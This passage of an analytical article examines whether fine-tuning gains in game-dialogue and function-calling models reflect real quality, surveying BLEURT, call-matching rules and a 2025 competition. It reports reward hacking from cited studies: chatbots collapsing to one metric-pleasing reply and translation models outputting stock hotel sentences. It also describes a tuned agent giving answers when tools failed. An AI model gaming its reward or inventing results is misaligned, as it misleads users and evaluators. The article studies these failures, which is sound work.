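*Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks* (Vázquez and Torres, 2026) groups sentences from four dialogue datasets by what they were meant to express. In MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about Cambridge, the system's goodbyes had 5,394 reference sentences, including "Thanks for using our system today!" and "You have a good day too". Both end a conversation properly, but they share almost no wording. But about half of the meanings in MultiWOZ had only one reference sentence.

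Vázquez and Torres also fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, and published individual BLEURT scores. In a health-coaching dataset, the model had to express agreement and wrote "Sure." The reply scored 0.09, although the 91 references included "Absolutely", "Of course" and "Yeah". A video game description scored 0.66 despite leaving out two of the required facts. Another description gave a game's age rating correctly, then added the nonsensical phrase "rated t (for physical)", and scored 0.61.

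The researchers regard the low score for "Sure." as a sign that BLEURT picks up nuances, since the references express different degrees of emphasis. A user who wants a yes would hardly notice the difference. Averaging over 91 references also lowers the score, because no reply can be close to all of them. These examples show that an acceptable reply can score far below a partly false one, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose them for their unusual scores and they come from different datasets.

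A reference can make even a better judge less accurate. Wakaki and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies with and without the reference. On replies from PersonaChat, a set of conversations between people with assigned personas, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.631 when a simple prompt included the reference and 0.693 when it did not. On the team's own data, with a more detailed prompt, the correlations were 0.689 with the reference and 0.714 without it. The weaker GPT-3.5 did marginally better with the reference, perhaps because it was less able to judge the conversation on its own.

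### Gaining points by writing like the reference writers

The effect of style is easiest to calculate with word overlap. Word F1, a common score for replies, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Wen and colleagues used the same ratio to find duplicates. Suppose a player asks what the Short Sword costs, the price is 50 gold, and the reference reply is "That fine blade costs 50 gold, traveller."

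| Reply | Words | Words shared with the reference | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Short Sword is 50 gold." | 6 | 2 | 2 × 2 ÷ (6 + 7) = 0.31 |
| "That blade costs 50 gold, traveller." | 6 | 6 | 2 × 6 ÷ (6 + 7) = 0.92 |
| "That fine blade costs 80 gold, traveller." | 7 | 6 | 2 × 6 ÷ (7 + 7) = 0.86 |

The first two replies are equally helpful, but a model's score would triple if it produced the first before fine-tuning and the second afterwards. The third reply gives the wrong price but still scores far above the first.

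BLEURT should score these replies more sensibly, since its training included many paraphrases and ratings of meaning, but comparing meanings doesn't help when the reference and the model's reply use different facts. Suppose the player asks why the sword is worth buying, and the game's data list an attack value of 15 and an advantage in night battles. If the reference mentions the night battles and the reply mentions the attack value, both are true and useful, but even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would give the reply a low score because the two mean different things. Fine-tuning teaches the model which facts the writers usually pick and how many they include, so a model that used to give full answers can come closer to short references by leaving facts out.

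An experiment with prompts shows how much a few examples of the reference writers' style can change BLEURT. Reed, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Jurassic is (almost) All You Need*, had the language model Jurassic-1 turn lists of facts into remarks for a chatbot. They put ten example remarks in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. The references came from hand-written templates. On sports facts, the average BLEURT score was 0.23 when the examples were also about sports, and between −0.49 and −0.57 when they were about films, music or television. (The study predates BLEURT-20, and negative scores were common with earlier versions.)

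The sports examples showed Jurassic-1 the templates. In one reference, a basketball player "has played on many famous teams such as" the Lakers. With sports examples, Jurassic-1 wrote that a footballer "has played as a part of famous teams, such as" the Los Angeles Dons. Familiar wording probably explains much of the rise, but the examples may also have helped the model state the facts correctly. Human raters judged only outputs generated from examples that matched the topic, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Fine-tuning usually uses many more than ten examples.

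In the study by Vázquez and Torres, scores generally rose most during the first of five passes through the training data. GPT-2 may have quickly picked up the format and phrasing that occur in every reference. But it also had to learn to turn a list of facts into a sentence, a real skill that it could have learned quickly too.

Sometimes a reply that matches the reference more closely is also a better reply. In one item from the health-coaching data, the model had to introduce travel as a topic, and the only reference was "Let's talk about travel." A fine-tuned model produced sentences such as "We will travel together", which do not introduce the topic. Another version, which had a similar example about cinema in its input, produced "Let's talk about travelling", and the average BLEURT score for the item rose from 0.36 to 0.69. The second version had copied a stock phrase, but that phrase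 introduced the topic as the task required.

### How well BLEURT agrees with people

The most relevant test of BLEURT on dialogue comes from an earlier edition of Sony's competition. Wakaki and colleagues took 15 conversations between two invented characters and collected replies for one character from 97 dialogue systems and two people. With seven turns per conversation, this gave 10,395 replies. Six trained annotators rated them from 1 to 5, considering qualities such as fluency, coherence, fit with the persona and resemblance to a human reply. They also rated whole conversations separately.

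The researchers then compared BLEURT's scores with these ratings. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their rankings agree. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

| What the annotators rated | What the comparison covers | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 10,395 replies | 0.347 | 0.331 |
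| Single replies | Averages for the 99 responders | 0.810 | 0.873 |
| Whole conversations | 1,485 conversations | 0.448 | 0.354 |
| Whole conversations | Averages for the 99 responders | 0.697 | 0.826 |

BLEURT is good at ranking the responders but poor at scoring individual replies. Its Pearson correlation with the ratings of single replies is 0.347, so a straight-line prediction from BLEURT accounts for about 12% (0.347 squared) of the variation in those ratings. Disagreement among the annotators limits how high any metric's correlation can be, but GPT-4 with the team's best prompt reached 0.714 on the same replies. BLEURT did better than BLEU (0.104) and BERTscore (0.269). It was also by far the best of the older metrics at ranking the responders by the ratings of their replies.

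These figures do not hold for every dataset. In an older benchmark that covers only a few models, BLEURT's Pearson correlation for single replies was 0.065 on PersonaChat and 0.216 on conversations about set topics.

The competition's leaderboard at that stage used word F1, and Wakaki and colleagues acknowledge that entrants may have designed their systems to score well on it. Word F1's Spearman correlation for the responders was only 0.120, too small to distinguish from chance. The metric may have become less informative once people competed on it, although ROUGE and BERTscore, which were not on the leaderboard, did no better. BLEURT's correlation of 0.873 was measured when entrants were not competing on it, so it may be too high for the 2025 edition, where BLEURT counted towards the score.

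Reed and colleagues compared BLEURT scores with human ratings. Their raters scored how many of the required facts each remark expressed and, separately, how coherent and natural it was. For the two models they tested, BLEURT's correlation with factual accuracy was 0.65 and 0.46, while its correlation with coherence was 0.02 and −0.05. Most remarks were rated close to the maximum of 3 for coherence, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to find. Still, a higher BLEURT score is better evidence that replies contain the expected facts than that they suit a conversation.

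Average BLEURT scores can understate an improvement as well as overstate one. The same study found no significant difference in BLEURT between Jurassic-1 and GPT-Neo, a much smaller model, but human raters found that Jurassic-1 expressed 89% of the required facts and GPT-Neo 77%. They also rated Jurassic-1 as more coherent.

### Why ranking many systems does not validate a comparison of one model with itself

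The correlation of 0.873 does not by itself justify trusting a BLEURT gain from fine-tuning, even though a developer also compares averages over many replies. The 99 responders differed in many ways. Some wrote fluent, fitting replies of a natural length, and others presumably wrote rambling or irrelevant ones. If the better responders also wrote more like the reference writers, a metric that measured only that likeness would still rank them highly.

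*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a definition that fits this problem. It applies to an attribute, such as length, that correlates with human ratings in the data used to validate a metric but not in a carefully chosen second dataset. The metric is spuriously correlated with the attribute if it agrees closely with human ratings on the first dataset but not on the second, and still follows the attribute on the second. The paper's example is a test of dialogue quality that contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would do extremely well on this test but would be of little use for choosing between two grammatical replies.

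For fine-tuning, the first set would be the 99 unlike responders, and the second would be replies from one model before and after training. The attribute would be likeness to the reference writers' style. A simplified formula shows why this matters. Suppose that a reply's score is

score = a × quality + c × likeness + noise,

where a and c are how strongly the metric responds to each. The gain from fine-tuning, averaged over many replies, is then roughly

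gain = a × change in quality + c × change in likeness.

Averaging over 105 replies per responder, as in ComperDial, shrinks random, independent errors to about a tenth of their original size. But a habit that fine-tuning adds to every reply does not average out, however large the test. In a comparison of many systems, quality and likeness may rise together, so a high correlation is weak evidence about the sizes of a and c. Fine-tuning on the writers' replies is certain to increase likeness, but the developer wants to find out how quality changes.

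Durmus and colleagues found large failures of this kind in summarisation. They tested metrics of whether a summary is faithful to its article against human ratings of 16 systems. One metric, DAE, ranked 80.4% of all pairs of systems correctly, but only 37.9% of pairs among the systems that were faithful and copied little from the article, which is worse than guessing. A simple measure of how much text a summary copies scored almost the same, at 81.0% and 40.5%. DAE's scores apparently depended on copying, which was no longer informative when all the systems copied little.

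They found similar signs in dialogue. On conversations about set topics, a combination of a reply's length and its predictability to a language model agreed with human ratings better than any of the three trained metrics they tested. Unlike BLEURT, all these metrics work without a reference, so the results show a risk for BLEURT but don't measure it. Fine-tuning also changes the misleading attribute a great deal, whereas it hardly varied in the summarisation test and so could have little effect on the metric's scores. After fine-tuning, the score can therefore rise clearly even when quality stays the same.

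### Metrics as training targets

Training a model directly for a high score should reveal whether a metric responds to something other than quality. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) used several dialogue metrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. The chatbot wrote a reply, the metric scored it, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. In many cases the chatbot ended up giving the same reply to everything. With the MAUDE metric and everyday conversations from DailyDialog, it settled on "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" This reply scored 0.985 on average, compared with 0.898 for replies written by people. With other metrics, the chatbot repeated the other speaker's words or inserted them into a fixed template.

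These metrics judge a reply without a reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that using references does not always prevent such failures, even though one fixed reply cannot resemble thousands of different references. The researchers first trained translation models in the ordinary way, then had each model generate 12 candidate translations of a sentence and made the candidates with higher BLEURT scores more probable.

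When the model translated from English into German, its BLEURT score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. Two nearly identical German sentences praising a hotel's location and staff accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test outputs. One of them scored 0.87 against the reference "123". The translation data contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data, which also came from translation, had a similar imbalance.

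This did not happen in translation into English, where other trained metrics rose along with BLEURT, which suggests real improvement or at least no collapse. English game dialogue has more in common with that case, though the study did not test dialogue. Ordinary fine-tuning is also unlikely to make a model produce hotel reviews, because it makes the references more probable and does not use BLEURT as a reward. A milder danger arises when a developer tries dozens of prompts and training settings and keeps the one with the highest BLEURT score. This also optimises for the metric, so some of the winning margin may come from BLEURT's errors.

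### Metrics outside their domain

BLEURT is itself a fine-tuned model, so its published accuracy may be partly due to similarity between its training and test data. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* that WMT often uses the same kinds of text, such as news, from year to year. When researchers train a metric on earlier ratings and test it on later ones, the two sets therefore often contain similar kinds of text.

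To test the metrics on unfamiliar material, the team collected about 25,000 expert judgements of biomedical translations in 11 language directions. A metric's agreement with people also depends on how hard the translations are to rank, so for both biomedical text and WMT's usual material, the team measured how much better each metric did than the average of BLEU and two other formulas that involve no training. For metrics fine-tuned on human ratings, including BLEURT, this advantage was much smaller on biomedical text, and for some it disappeared. BERTscore and Prism, a metric based on a paraphrasing model, are not trained on human ratings and had no comparable loss. Metrics that prompt a large language model to judge translations had a very large loss, but it is hard to interpret because the models' developers have not published their training data.

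The study covers one unfamiliar domain, where COMET, a fine-tuned metric that works on similar principles to BLEURT, still matched human judgments more closely than any other metric. But conversation with a fantasy shopkeeper probably differs more from translated news than a medical abstract does, because the task changes as well as the vocabulary. The low correlations for single replies in ComperDial are consistent with this larger difference, although the one-to-many problem could also explain them.

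Relatively few ratings from the new domain can improve a metric. When Zouhar and colleagues added 1,000 biomedical judgements to COMET's training data, its correlation with human judgements rose from 0.287 to 0.313, and with 6,000 it reached 0.328. Developers can also train BLEURT further on their own ratings, so a game studio could adapt it to its characters. The studio would need to include rated replies from fine-tuned models, including some that are well phrased but wrong. If it had ratings only for untuned models, whose best replies might also be the closest to the writers' style, the adapted metric could learn to give higher scores for the style itself.

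## How function calls are scored, and what fine-tuning changes in the score

Function calls vary less in style than replies do, and a short program can check whether the shopkeeper model's call looks up the price of the Short Sword. The program compares that call with one the dataset's makers wrote, but often several calls would work for the same request. When the comparison is stricter, fine-tuning can raise the score more by teaching the model which of those calls the makers preferred.

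### From matching calls to a score

A turn may need several calls or none, so the program has to compare two lists. Huang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a model for the 2025 competition, paired each predicted call with at most one reference call. A pair counted as correct if the function name and the arguments matched. Two measures follow:

precision = correct calls ÷ predicted calls

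recall = correct calls ÷ reference calls.

Unneeded calls lower precision, and missing calls lower recall. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a player asks what the Short Sword costs, and the reference contains one call, check_price with item_name set to "Short Sword". The model makes this call and also looks up the sword's attack value. One of its two calls is correct, so precision is 0.5. It made the only reference call, so recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. If fine-tuning removes the second call, the score for the turn rises to 1, although the player learns the price either way. The score would also be 0.67 if the extra call sold the player a sword they had only asked about, because F1 gives every wrong call the same weight.

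A small difference in wording can lower the score more than an extra call does. Suppose another player wants a weapon that costs more than 100 gold. The reference call has the arguments price: "100" and operator: "more than", but the model writes ">" for the operator. If the game accepts both forms, the search finds the same weapons. But exact matching counts the model's only call as wrong, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0. A tuned model that has learned to write "more than" scores 1 on all three.

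The ">" in this example comes from a real case, in which Huang and colleagues wrote a program to correct their models' calls after generation. The program changed ">" to "more than", merged several small checks into a single call, and removed conflicting actions, such as selling an item that the player had equipped. Together with shorter inputs and better prompts, these corrections raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the tool-using task from 0.46 to 0.55 without any training. Preventing a wrong sale clearly helps the player, but changing the operator helps only if the game's search tool rejects ">".

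The team's printed training reward differs slightly from F1. It divides by the larger of 1 and precision + recall, presumably to avoid dividing by zero when both are 0. The two formulas agree whenever precision and recall add up to at least 1, which is always true when the reference has one call and the model makes that call. They differ when most calls in a longer list are wrong. If the reference has four calls and the model makes four, of which one matches, precision and recall are both 0.25. F1 is then 0.25, but the printed reward is 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.125. This formula affected what the team's model learned but not the competition score, which the organisers computed.

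### What each matching rule accepts

Exact matching is the strictest of the common rules. The others either allow some differences in a call's form or score only its result.

| Rule | What it accepts | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The reference's name and argument values, character for character | "short sword" for "Short Sword", even if the game ignores capitals |
| Similarity threshold | Argument text close enough in meaning to the reference | Text below the threshold, even if it finds the same weapons |
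| Syntax-tree match | Arguments in a different order or layout, and any value on a list of accepted ones | Values of the wrong type, and good values that the list omits |
| State check | Any series of calls that leaves the database as intended | Any other final state |

According to AIcrowd, the competition required some arguments to match the reference exactly and counted the others as matches if their similarity in meaning was above a set threshold. This should accept many harmless rewordings, but it also makes the score sensitive to small changes near the threshold. If the threshold were 0.80, for example, a tuned model whose search phrases rose from 0.79 to 0.81 in similarity would gain full credit for each of them, even though the searches might return the same results as before.

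Syntax-tree matching is best known from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The method breaks each call into a function name, argument names and values, then compares the parts. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses the leaderboard as a test, says the method allows differences in argument order and formatting but enforces correct types, so a number in quotation marks may fail where the same number without them passes. In the version of the rules given in *UniACE* (2026), function names must match exactly, including capitals, so get_weather and Get_Weather count as different functions, as they reasonably should, since many programming languages also distinguish them.

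A state check suits tasks that change something. The leaderboard's multi-turn section has 200 such tasks, and *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) reports that success depends on the final state of the environment, so a model can pass by a different route from the reference. But a state check alone would miss most of what the shopkeeper does. Looking up a price leaves the database unchanged, so a model that invents the price also passes.

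The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. The leaderboard scores some calls by matching syntax trees and others by running them and checking the results. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of score for its fine-tuned model, Hammer-7B. Under syntax-tree matching, Hammer-7B scored 78.7 and a version of GPT-4 scored 85.5. On the calls that were run, Hammer-7B scored 89.7 and GPT-4 scored 89.3. Differences between the questions in the two parts of the test may explain part of this change.

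Whether a difference in an argument is harmless depends on the tool. A search by meaning will handle "dagger for a mage", while a lookup by exact name may return nothing for "shortsword". Models do not always recover from such a failure. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that models such as Gemini-3-Flash often responded to an error or an empty result by repeating the call with the same arguments. A developer who knows how the tools handle unusual input can tell which argument conventions matter to users.

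### Skills that fine-tuning can teach

A model can learn from reference calls how to write calls that the game can run, with every required argument present and of the right type. It can also learn which tool answers which kind of question and how to take arguments from the conversation. When a player who has been discussing the Short Sword asks "How much is it?", the model has to work out what "it" means before it can check the price. Improvements in these skills are real gains because mistakes affect the player. An invalid call returns an error, and a call with the wrong tool or weapon returns facts that the player did not ask for.

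Arguments are harder to get right than function names. Buakhaw and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the competition's training conversations, and with the basic prompt it matched 62% of function names but only 23% of arguments. Their best prompt raised these figures to 71% and 36%. Most of the room for improvement is therefore in the arguments, where it is hardest to separate gains in skill from gains in following the data's conventions. Writing "Long Sword" instead of "Short Sword" names the wrong item, while writing ">" instead of "more than" keeps the meaning, but both count as argument errors and a single percentage does not show how many there are of each.

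Producing calls in a valid format is a real improvement, but a developer can often get it without fine-tuning. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard with altered tool definitions and extra tools. The model got 58.0% right. They then added a short program that checked each call against the tool's definition and, if it found an error, gave the model a description of the error and another try. Accuracy rose to 80.5%. In a separate run, a second try without the error description raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 61.0%.

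Whether calls are split or merged depends mostly on the dataset's conventions. Suppose a player wants a light sword for less than 100 gold. One writer might search once with both conditions, while another might search separately by weight and price, then compare the results. If the reference contains the single search and the model makes two, neither call matches and the model scores 0, even if it recommends the right sword. A state check would not penalise the model, because searches don't change the state.

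### Turns that need no call

Some turns, such as a player saying "Good morning", need no function call. Huang and colleagues set the reward to 1 when the reference has no call and the model makes none. This is sensible, but it lets a model gain points by learning how often the dataset's makers use tools. In an invented test with 100 turns, 40 of which need no call, a model that never calls a function scores 0.40 even if it knows nothing about the game's weapons. A model that makes a call on every turn scores 0 on those 40 turns, however well it handles the rest.

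Untuned models can have a lot to gain from learning when annotators would call a function. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) compared models' behaviour with that of human annotators who had written both sides of a set of conversations. Llama 3.1 70B made a function call in 184 of the 331 turns where the annotators' assistant gave the user information, and in 81 of the 110 turns where it asked the user for information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 51 and 29 of these turns, respectively. Some of these calls would have done harm, such as booking a flight before the user had given a date. Others may reflect a different view of when to look something up. For example, one writer might have the assistant recheck a price it quoted two turns earlier, while another might have it repeat the price without checking.

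Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at recognising when no available function fits a request. Lin and colleagues trained small models on xlam-function-calling-60k, a public set of function calls, and noticed that this ability declined as the models got better at making calls. The team then took 7,500 training examples, removed the correct function from the list of tools and changed the reference answer to an empty list. In a separate experiment with 10,000 examples in total, the overall result was best when about 10% were of this kind. Higher shares made the model better at declining but worse at calling.

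*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on tool-using conversations in which every task had a solution. When an essential tool failed and no other could replace it, the correct response was to say that the task could not be completed. The original model did so in 12.2% of cases and the tuned model in 0.2%. The tuned model usually gave an answer anyway, as if the error message were a normal result. Replacing 30% of the training data with altered examples, some of which ended in a justified refusal, raised the tuned model's rate of correct responses to 99.6%.

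Test data from the same source as the training data would not reveal this damage, because it too would contain only solvable tasks. The measured gain would include the improvement on those tasks but not the loss on others. For example, a model with an excellent score would still give players invented prices when a shop's price tool failed.

### Familiar names

After training on many questions that lead to check_price, a model may choose this function by its name and make little use of its description. This fails when another game uses the same name for a function that returns the price the merchant will pay for a player's own weapons. Lin and colleagues describe similar problems with arguments. For example, a model that has learned to give a timeout as a number of seconds may keep doing so when a new tool expects text such as "10s".

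To measure how much models rely on function and argument names, the Hammer paper replaced those names with random strings in Seal-Tools, a tool-use test. The descriptions still contained everything needed to make the right call, but the accuracy of xLAM-1B-fc, a model fine-tuned for function calling, dropped sharply. The paper's own model, Hammer, lost much less. It was trained with function masking, which replaces names in the training data in the same way, so the model has to read the descriptions to find the right function.

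The results for models built on Deepseek-Coder suggest how much a measured gain depends on the choice of test. xLAM-7B-fc was trained on xlam-function-calling-60k with the names intact. Lin and colleagues trained another version on the same data with masked names, plus their 7,500 examples that need no call. None of the tests came from the training data. The scores are F1, from 0 to 100, for calls in which both the function and the arguments are right.

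| Test | Original Deepseek-Coder | xLAM-7B-fc | Version with masked names |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, level 1 | 56.7 | 80.7 | 75.2 |
| API-Bank, level 2 | 39.6 | 64.2 | 60.0 |
| Tool-Alpaca | 20.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Seal-Tools | 65.5 | 76.9 | 93.2 |
| Nexus Raven | 46.5 | 57.5 | 83.4 |

xLAM-7B-fc gained about 24 points on API-Bank but 11 on Nexus Raven, so the gain a developer reports depends on which test they use. The version with masked names did slightly worse on API-Bank but much better on Seal-Tools and Nexus Raven. Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to how closely a test's naming style resembles that of the training data. The comparison cannot prove this, because the two models also differ in their training methods and the extra examples. But both improved on every test, so a good part of what they learned was useful with unfamiliar tools.

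A smaller experiment isolates the effect of masking better. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on the training split of Seal-Tools and masked the names in a varying share of examples. With a high share masked, the model improved more slowly on the Seal-Tools test but did better on API-Bank. Part of the advantage of less masking on the Seal-Tools test therefore seems to have come from names, and to have reduced performance elsewhere. A developer who chose the training method by the Seal-Tools score would have picked the version that generalised less well.

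### How much of a gain survives a change of tools

Lv and colleagues provide the clearest test of how changing the tools affects a fine-tuning gain. They built a sandbox with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, including their coordinates, phone numbers and ticket prices. They replaced the real names and numbers with random strings so that the model could not answer from memory. The 6,050 training examples and 880 test examples used the same tools but different places, so the test examples resembled the training examples without repeating them, as in most fine-tuning projects.

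The team scored the final answers and did not compare calls with a reference, so a model got no credit merely for phrasing an argument as the makers did. Accuracy rose from about 29% to 82%, a real improvement for these tools. The team then changed get_adult_cost_by_name, the tool that calculates adult ticket prices, and tested both models again.

| Version of the price tool | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
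|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 29.3% | 82.3% | 53.0 points |
| New name with the same meaning | 30.0% | 78.5% | 48.5 points |
| "1" inserted in the name (get_1_adult_cost_by_name) | 29.2% | 66.9% | 37.7 points |
| Old name now has another purpose, and a new tool gives prices | 20.6% | about 41% | about 20 points |

Giving the tool a new name with the same meaning lowered the tuned model's score only slightly. Adding a stray "1" to the name lowered it by 15 points, probably because the model often wrote the name as it had learned it. Similar small insertions in the names of two other tools lowered the score by less than one point each, so the effect varies a lot between tools. In the last row, the old tool was described as now calculating only service fees, but the tuned model often still used it for prices.

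After 200 of the 800 training steps, this last change removed almost all of the gain. At that point, the tuned model scored 65.6% on the ordinary test, 36 points above the original. With the old name repurposed, it scored 21.1%, compared with 20.6% for the original. The recorded rate of calls to the old tool was 37.9% for the tuned model and 1.6% for the original. Developers would rarely repurpose an old name this way, so the test shows how strongly the model relied on the name but gives little indication of how often users would notice.

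Changing the requests, by contrast, widened the tuned model's lead over the original. When Lv and colleagues rewrote the questions in vague or colloquial language, the tuned model's accuracy fell only from 82.3% to 78.3%, while the original's fell from 29.3% to 20.9%. When they buried the request in irrelevant detail, the tuned model scored 75.2% and the original 14.0%. The wider lead is good evidence that fine-tuning had taught the model to understand what users wanted. Since the same model was robust to new wording from users but fragile when tool names changed, the result of a single robustness test could have depended on which of the two it altered.

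The training signal also mattered. The team trained a second version with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and, to a lesser extent, correct format. It scored 91.4% on the ordinary test, 90.9% with the inserted "1" and 87.7% with the new name. Kim and colleagues also rewarded results in their Korean study, and found that much of the gain carried over to unfamiliar services. But reinforcement learning does not guarantee that gains will carry over. Huang and colleagues rewarded agreement with reference calls, which can reinforce the makers' conventions just as imitation does.

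The study used one small model from 2024 and a narrow set of tools, and larger models may depend less on names. The weakness can also be avoided by mixing altered examples into the training data. When 30% of the examples were altered, the fully trained model's accuracy on the repurposed tool was 4.1% lower than its ordinary result in relative terms, compared with 50.4% lower when none were.

### Rephrased requests and longer tool lists

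The scoring itself may also cause a drop in score after a test is changed. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) took 200 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and had a language model rephrase the requests without changing their meaning. One of the researchers checked 50 of the rephrased requests and found no errors. The nine models they tested still scored lower, in most cases by 13% to 19%. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, fell from 0.965 to 0.825.

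Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatches in argument values. For example, one request asked for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the rephrased version said "Miami,FL". Models then set the location to "Miami, FL". The program rejected this clear location because the list of accepted values contained "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", though it would have accepted the state abbreviation alone. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of these failures to the evaluation method rather than the models.

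The same list can also create an apparent gain from fine-tuning. A model trained on data by the same makers might learn to write "Miami, Florida" however the user typed the city's name. It would recover the lost points and appear more robust to rephrasing, but users would get the same forecast as before. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning, which would reduce the problem. Alkhouli and colleagues do this for text arguments, using a similarity model to give partial credit, which also avoids the sudden jump in score at a threshold.

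Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor also added related tools to each task without rewording the requests, which increased the average number of tools from 2.7 to 5.6. Scores fell by much less, between 1% and 8%, but more of the errors were real. Some models chose the wrong function or made two calls where one was enough. The score can still be too strict. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one model requested the whole league table instead of the club's ranking. The program marked this as wrong, although a model could read the position from the table and tell the user.

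In the newer study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, adding tools with similar descriptions caused most of the failures, while changing only descriptions or argument names caused fewer. The researchers translated the reference calls into the new argument names before scoring, so that a model following the new definitions would not be marked wrong. In the leaderboard tasks, the changes made Qwen3.5-9B fail on 45 calls it had previously got right. All 45 were invalid or incomplete, so a program could detect them without knowing the right answer. In a second set of 300 tasks based on group conversations, 20 of the 22 such failures were also invalid or incomplete.

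Such changes happen in practice. The team examined 11 change-log entries from Notion and Stripe, two companies whose services other programs call. Six involved changes to documentation or arguments like those in the experiment, and three more resembled the addition of similar tools. Eleven entries are too few to show how often each kind occurs. Another recent test, *ToolRobustBench* (2026), rewrites tool descriptions to remove phrases that directly match the user's words, so a model can't choose a tool based on that match alone.

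The two studies with results show that altered tests lower scores even for general models, but neither compares a model before and after fine-tuning. A developer therefore cannot attribute a drop to fine-tuning without testing the original model on the same changes. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, repurposing the price tool lowered the original model's accuracy too, by almost 9 points.

### Calls within a conversation

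Most of these tests contain a single request. CONFETTI, the test by Alkhouli and colleagues, scores 506 function calls across 109 conversations in which users change their minds, leave out details or describe a problem without saying what they want. The best of the 11 models tested, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored about 41%, far below the 90% or more that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor report for other models on the original single-request tasks. The models in both studies are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

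For each call, the program gives the model the correct conversation so far, including the correct earlier calls and their results. This makes models easy to compare, but it also means that a mistake in one call doesn't affect later ones. If the shopkeeper looks up the wrong sword in the second turn, the test replaces that call with the right one before the third. In a real game, the player would have to notice the error and correct it.

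The correct history also contains examples of the makers' conventions. Alkhouli and colleagues warn that models can pick up the reference's style from this history and so score better in later turns. An untuned model has more to learn from these examples than a tuned one, which already knows the conventions. The correct history may therefore reduce the part of a measured gain that comes from matching the conventions, at least late in a conversation. It may also hide differences in how well the two models recover from mistakes.

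Turns that need several calls in a row are much harder. Alkhouli and colleagues multiply the scores of the individual calls, so two calls that score 0.5 each give 0.25. Nova Pro scored 52.6% when a turn needed one call and 17.3% when it needed two, even though the second call always followed a correct first one. Multiplying magnifies gains from learning conventions as well as gains in skill, so a tuned model that learns the dataset makers' wording for one argument can raise a whole sequence's score from near zero to near one.

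The reference calls may contain arguments that nobody could infer from the conversation. Alkhouli and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to identify arguments that a model had made up, and as a check they also gave it the reference calls. It accepted only 83.1% of the reference arguments. Some of the rejections are surely GPT-4o-mini's errors. But where an annotator filled in a value that the user never gave, a model can match it only by guessing or by learning what these annotators usually wrote.

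## A 2025 competition for game characters, scored by function calls and BLEURT

At least six teams in the Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge 2025 published reports on what raised or lowered their scores. Most made large gains on the task with function calls, some by training and some by prompting alone. Their gains on the task without function calls were much smaller.

### Tasks, tracks and hidden test data

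AIcrowd lists three tasks. In Task 1, the character had to call functions, for example to look up or sell a weapon, and then reply. In Task 2, the character only talked. In Task 3, the organisers ran one system on the tests for both Task 1 and Task 2. Each task had two tracks. In the GPU track, teams could use any model, including a fine-tuned one, that ran on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. In the API track, they could only write prompts and supporting code for GPT-4o-mini.

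The organisers supplied 40 training conversations for each of the first two tasks. Buakhaw and colleagues counted 20 merchants and 20 guild receptionists in the Task 2 set. Teams could also add their own data. The test conversations had the same format but different player intentions. The competition ran from April to June 2025, with a warm-up and two main rounds, and the organisers changed the test data for each round. For Round 2, they added more varied game worlds and more functions, according to AIcrowd's *Round 2 is now live!* Scores from Rounds 1 and 2 therefore can't be compared, even for the same system.

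Under AIcrowd's *Commonsense Persona-Grounded Dialogue Challenge Official Rules*, teams saw their score on only part of the hidden test data during each round, and the final ranking used the full set. The rules also prohibited teams from using test data to improve their models. These rules make contamination unlikely, but they do not prevent the test data from resembling the training data. Teams could not measure that resemblance because the test data stayed hidden.

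| Task | Automatic score | Basis of the final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1: with function calls | Average of function-call score and BLEURT | Automatic score |
| 2: without function calls | Average of an LLM judge's score and BLEURT | Human comparison of the top eight teams |
| 3: both | Average of the Task 1 and Task 2 scores | Task 1 automatic rank plus Task 2 human rank |

### Why the organisers combined two metrics

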